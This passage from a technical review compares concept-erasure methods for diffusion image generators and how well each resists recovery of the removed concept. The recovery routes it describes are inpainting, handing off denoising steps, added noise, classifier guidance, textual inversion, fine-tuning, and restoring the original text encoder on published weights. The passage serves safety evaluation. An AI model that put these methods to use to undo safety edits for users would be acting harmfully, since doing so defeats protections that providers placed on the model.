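- gradient ascent, which trains the U-Net to make the target less likely;
- Task Vector, which first trains the U-Net to draw the target more readily, giving weights $\theta_+$, and then moves the original weights the opposite way, to $\theta - \alpha(\theta_+ - \theta)$;
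- STEREO, which searches for strong adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.

One test gave the edited model a picture of the concept with the central part masked out. In another, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. A third added extra random noise after each step, so that the generator could depart from its usual path. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the removed concept. The last row comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran two of the tests on HiRM-S.

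| Method | Prompted by name | Gap filled in | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
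| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| HiRM-S (encoder edit) | – | – | 9.4 | – | 7.0 | 81.1 |

Every generator edit looks successful when the prompt names the concept. The edits differ much more when the edited model has to finish a picture that the original model started. After ten steps by the original model, UCE completes the concept in 62 per cent of pictures, not far below the unedited model's 78 per cent. In one example, five steps were enough for a U-Net edited by UCE to return to Van Gogh's style. In the same study, RECE resists optimised prompts well, with only 7 per cent of attacks succeeding, but it completes the concept in 45 per cent of pictures after ten steps. STEREO still blocks the concept after five steps but partly fails after ten.

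The high scores for filling in a gap are weaker evidence about the methods than they appear, because the classifier assesses the whole picture, and most of the evidence for a church may lie outside the mask. A generator that had never learned about churches might also continue the visible walls and roof plausibly. The CLIP score inside the mask avoids the first problem. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues class as avoidance, scored lower than gradient ascent, their clearest case of destruction. In the example pictures, the model edited with Task Vector filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it had withstood optimised inputs.

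Adding extra noise requires neither a picture nor an optimised prompt, and it sometimes brought back a church where optimised prompts had failed. Many ordinary samplers already add some fresh noise at each step. With one of these, DDPM, the removed concept appeared in 13 per cent of pictures for ESD-u, 17 for UCE and 20 for ESD-x, whereas Lu and colleagues report almost none with a sampler that adds no noise. A removal tested with only one sampler may therefore be less complete than it looks. Lu and colleagues ran the extra-noise test several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept's name, so the figures for that test are not success rates for a single attempt.

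They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the edited model a nonzero chance of drawing the concept. The proof assumes that the model has kept traces of the concept, which is the point in question, and the chance could still be too small to matter.

The published version of the study adds a fourth test, which steers the denoising with a separate classifier. This small network is trained to recognise the concept in noisy grids, and its gradient moves the grid towards the concept at each step. Lu and colleagues report that the test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier was trained on pictures of the concept, so some of the information in the result may come from the classifier rather than the edited generator. Editing the text encoder cannot block this route, because the steering acts directly on the image grid.

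Based on these results, UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u fall under avoidance, while gradient ascent comes closest to destruction. Task Vector, STEREO and RECE are harder to classify because each does well on some tests and badly on others. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without eliminating it.

The methods that come closest to destroying the removed concept also do the most damage to other concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognised other concepts in only about 52 per cent of pictures, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for UCE, RECE and ESD. These two methods may resist attempts to bring the concept back partly because the generator draws everything worse. General damage can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent, because the removed concept was recognisable in only 1 to 3 per cent of pictures, and damage of that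 size would leave it recognisable far more often.

### The same tests on an edited encoder

HiRM-S does surprisingly well for an edit that leaves the generator unchanged. The concept appeared in 9.4 per cent of pictures after the original model had completed five steps, about a quarter of the rate for ESD-x, and in 7.0 per cent with extra noise. Lee and colleagues did not report results for filling in a gap or for ten completed steps, where STEREO's resistance weakened.

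HiRM-S also kept 81.1 per cent of other concepts, the highest figure in the table. That is even slightly above the 78 per cent that the unedited model scored on the 13 concepts in Lu and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues ran only their own method and took the other methods' figures from Lu and colleagues, so small differences may come from the set-up.

These results don't show that the generator has lost the concept, because both tests still send the prompt through the edited encoder. When the U-Net takes over a half-formed church after five steps, the remaining 45 steps follow a conditioning embedding that HiRM-S has moved towards something else, and guidance amplifies the embedding's effect. The 9.4 per cent measures how often the half-formed picture survives this effect. Restoring the original encoder gives back the unedited model, and the figure returns to about 78 per cent.

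The results for UCE support this reading. Like HiRM-S, UCE in effect changes only the conditioning embedding and leaves the U-Net intact, but the concept returns in 43 per cent of pictures with UCE and 9 per cent with HiRM-S. ESD-u, which retrains most of the U-Net, falls between them at 33 per cent. A low rate can therefore occur because the edited embedding steers the U-Net strongly towards something else, or because the U-Net can no longer draw the concept.

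A tester could separate the two by having each edited model finish the picture with an empty caption, or fill in a gap without naming what belongs there. An intact U-Net would probably finish many of the churches, but one edited by gradient ascent might not. That result would show a clear advantage to editing the generator, for which the present figures are only weak evidence.

### Relearning

A removed concept can also return when someone fine-tunes the edited model. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses fine-tuning to test whether removal is reversible, because small changes to the weights may be enough to bring a concept back if the model has kept usable traces of it. Attackers could do this deliberately, and the paper warns that ordinary users might do it by accident. According to the paper, earlier research had examined the fragility of removal almost entirely through prompts.

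In Farashah and colleagues' tests of TEA, attackers can read the model's weights but can't change them, so the tests exclude relearning. The researchers leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

Lu and colleagues tested textual inversion, which is close to relearning but trains only one new word vector and leaves all other weights fixed. It brought the concept back in 71 per cent of pictures for UCE, 66 for ESD-x, 58 for RECE and 32 for ESD-u, but in only about 6 per cent for Task Vector and STEREO and under 1 per cent for gradient ascent. Fine-tuning the weights gives the optimiser more freedom than training a single vector, so relearning is probably easy after the first four edits. The low rates for the other three don't rule out easy relearning, because a generator might quickly relearn a concept that no single word vector can make it draw.

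An encoder edit should be at least as easy to reverse on purpose, because the generator can already draw the concept and training only has to reconnect a word with it. TEA also changes the encoder's weights very little. It makes about 16 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, and its optimiser usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Most weights should therefore end within about 0.00016 of their original values. Fine-tuning of similar length could reverse changes that small if its gradients point in the right direction. This is an inference from the set-up, and a direct test might show that the edit is harder to reverse than the small weight changes suggest.

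An encoder edit could instead be less vulnerable to accidental relearning. People who fine-tune Stable Diffusion on their own pictures usually train the U-Net and keep the text encoder frozen, which changes the weights that a generator edit modified but leaves an encoder edit intact. Whether the U-Net can still relearn the concept depends on the encoder's output. If the edited encoder gives "church" a distinctive vector that no longer produces churches, and the user's pictures include churches with that word in their captions, the U-Net can learn to draw a church from the new vector. If the edit gives "church" exactly the same embedding as "building", the U-Net can't learn to treat the two words differently, although it may start drawing more churches for both.

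### A text-only service and published weights

How much the intact generator matters depends on who controls the inputs. On a hosted service that accepts only text, the company samples the starting noise and runs the encoder, so users can reach the generator only through the edited encoder $\tau'$. They can't restore the original encoder, supply a partly denoised image or fine-tune anything. The remaining risk is a prompt that still produces the removed concept, and the best encoder edits did well against such prompts. Lee and colleagues say HiRM is intended for this setting, where a provider or platform is in control.

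The number of attempts matters even here. If a prompt produces the concept with probability $r$ each time, the probability of at least one such picture in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n .$$

If a model with an edited text encoder still draws the removed concept in a fraction $r = 0.01$ of its pictures, a user who generates 100 pictures has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one that shows it. Generator edits have the same problem, and limiting the number of attempts helps with both.

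If the service lets users upload pictures to edit or extend, the starting grid can carry the concept, and the encoder controls only the accompanying text. HiRM-S's 9.4 per cent is mildly encouraging here, but the prompt in that test named the removed concept and so triggered the edit. A user who uploads a picture can write a harmless prompt, which the edited encoder is supposed to encode as it did before the edit. A generator edit that responds to image features, such as GLoCE's gates, could in principle still take effect.

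If a model's weights are published, users can undo an encoder edit completely, without any training, by restoring the public CLIP encoder. Adding a generator edit then helps only as much as that edit works by itself. For example, if a copy of FLUX has both the generator edit ESD and the encoder edit HiRM-R, restoring the original CLIP encoder leaves only ESD, which lets through more than three times as many of the Ring-16 attacks as the two edits together.

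Publishing an edited generator protects more only if the original generator stays private. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4 has been public for years, so users can download it. For a new model, a company could edit the generator before release and never publish the earlier version. Users would then have to recover the concept through pictures, optimised inputs or fine-tuning, which would probably take little effort after UCE or ESD. Gradient ascent resisted most of Lu and colleagues' tests, but it also makes the generator draw many other things noticeably worse.

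If a company trains its own text encoder and publishes only the edited copy, users can't swap the original back in, which would be the quickest way around the edit. But the generator could still draw the concept, so a reference picture or a short round of fine-tuning might be enough to bring it back.
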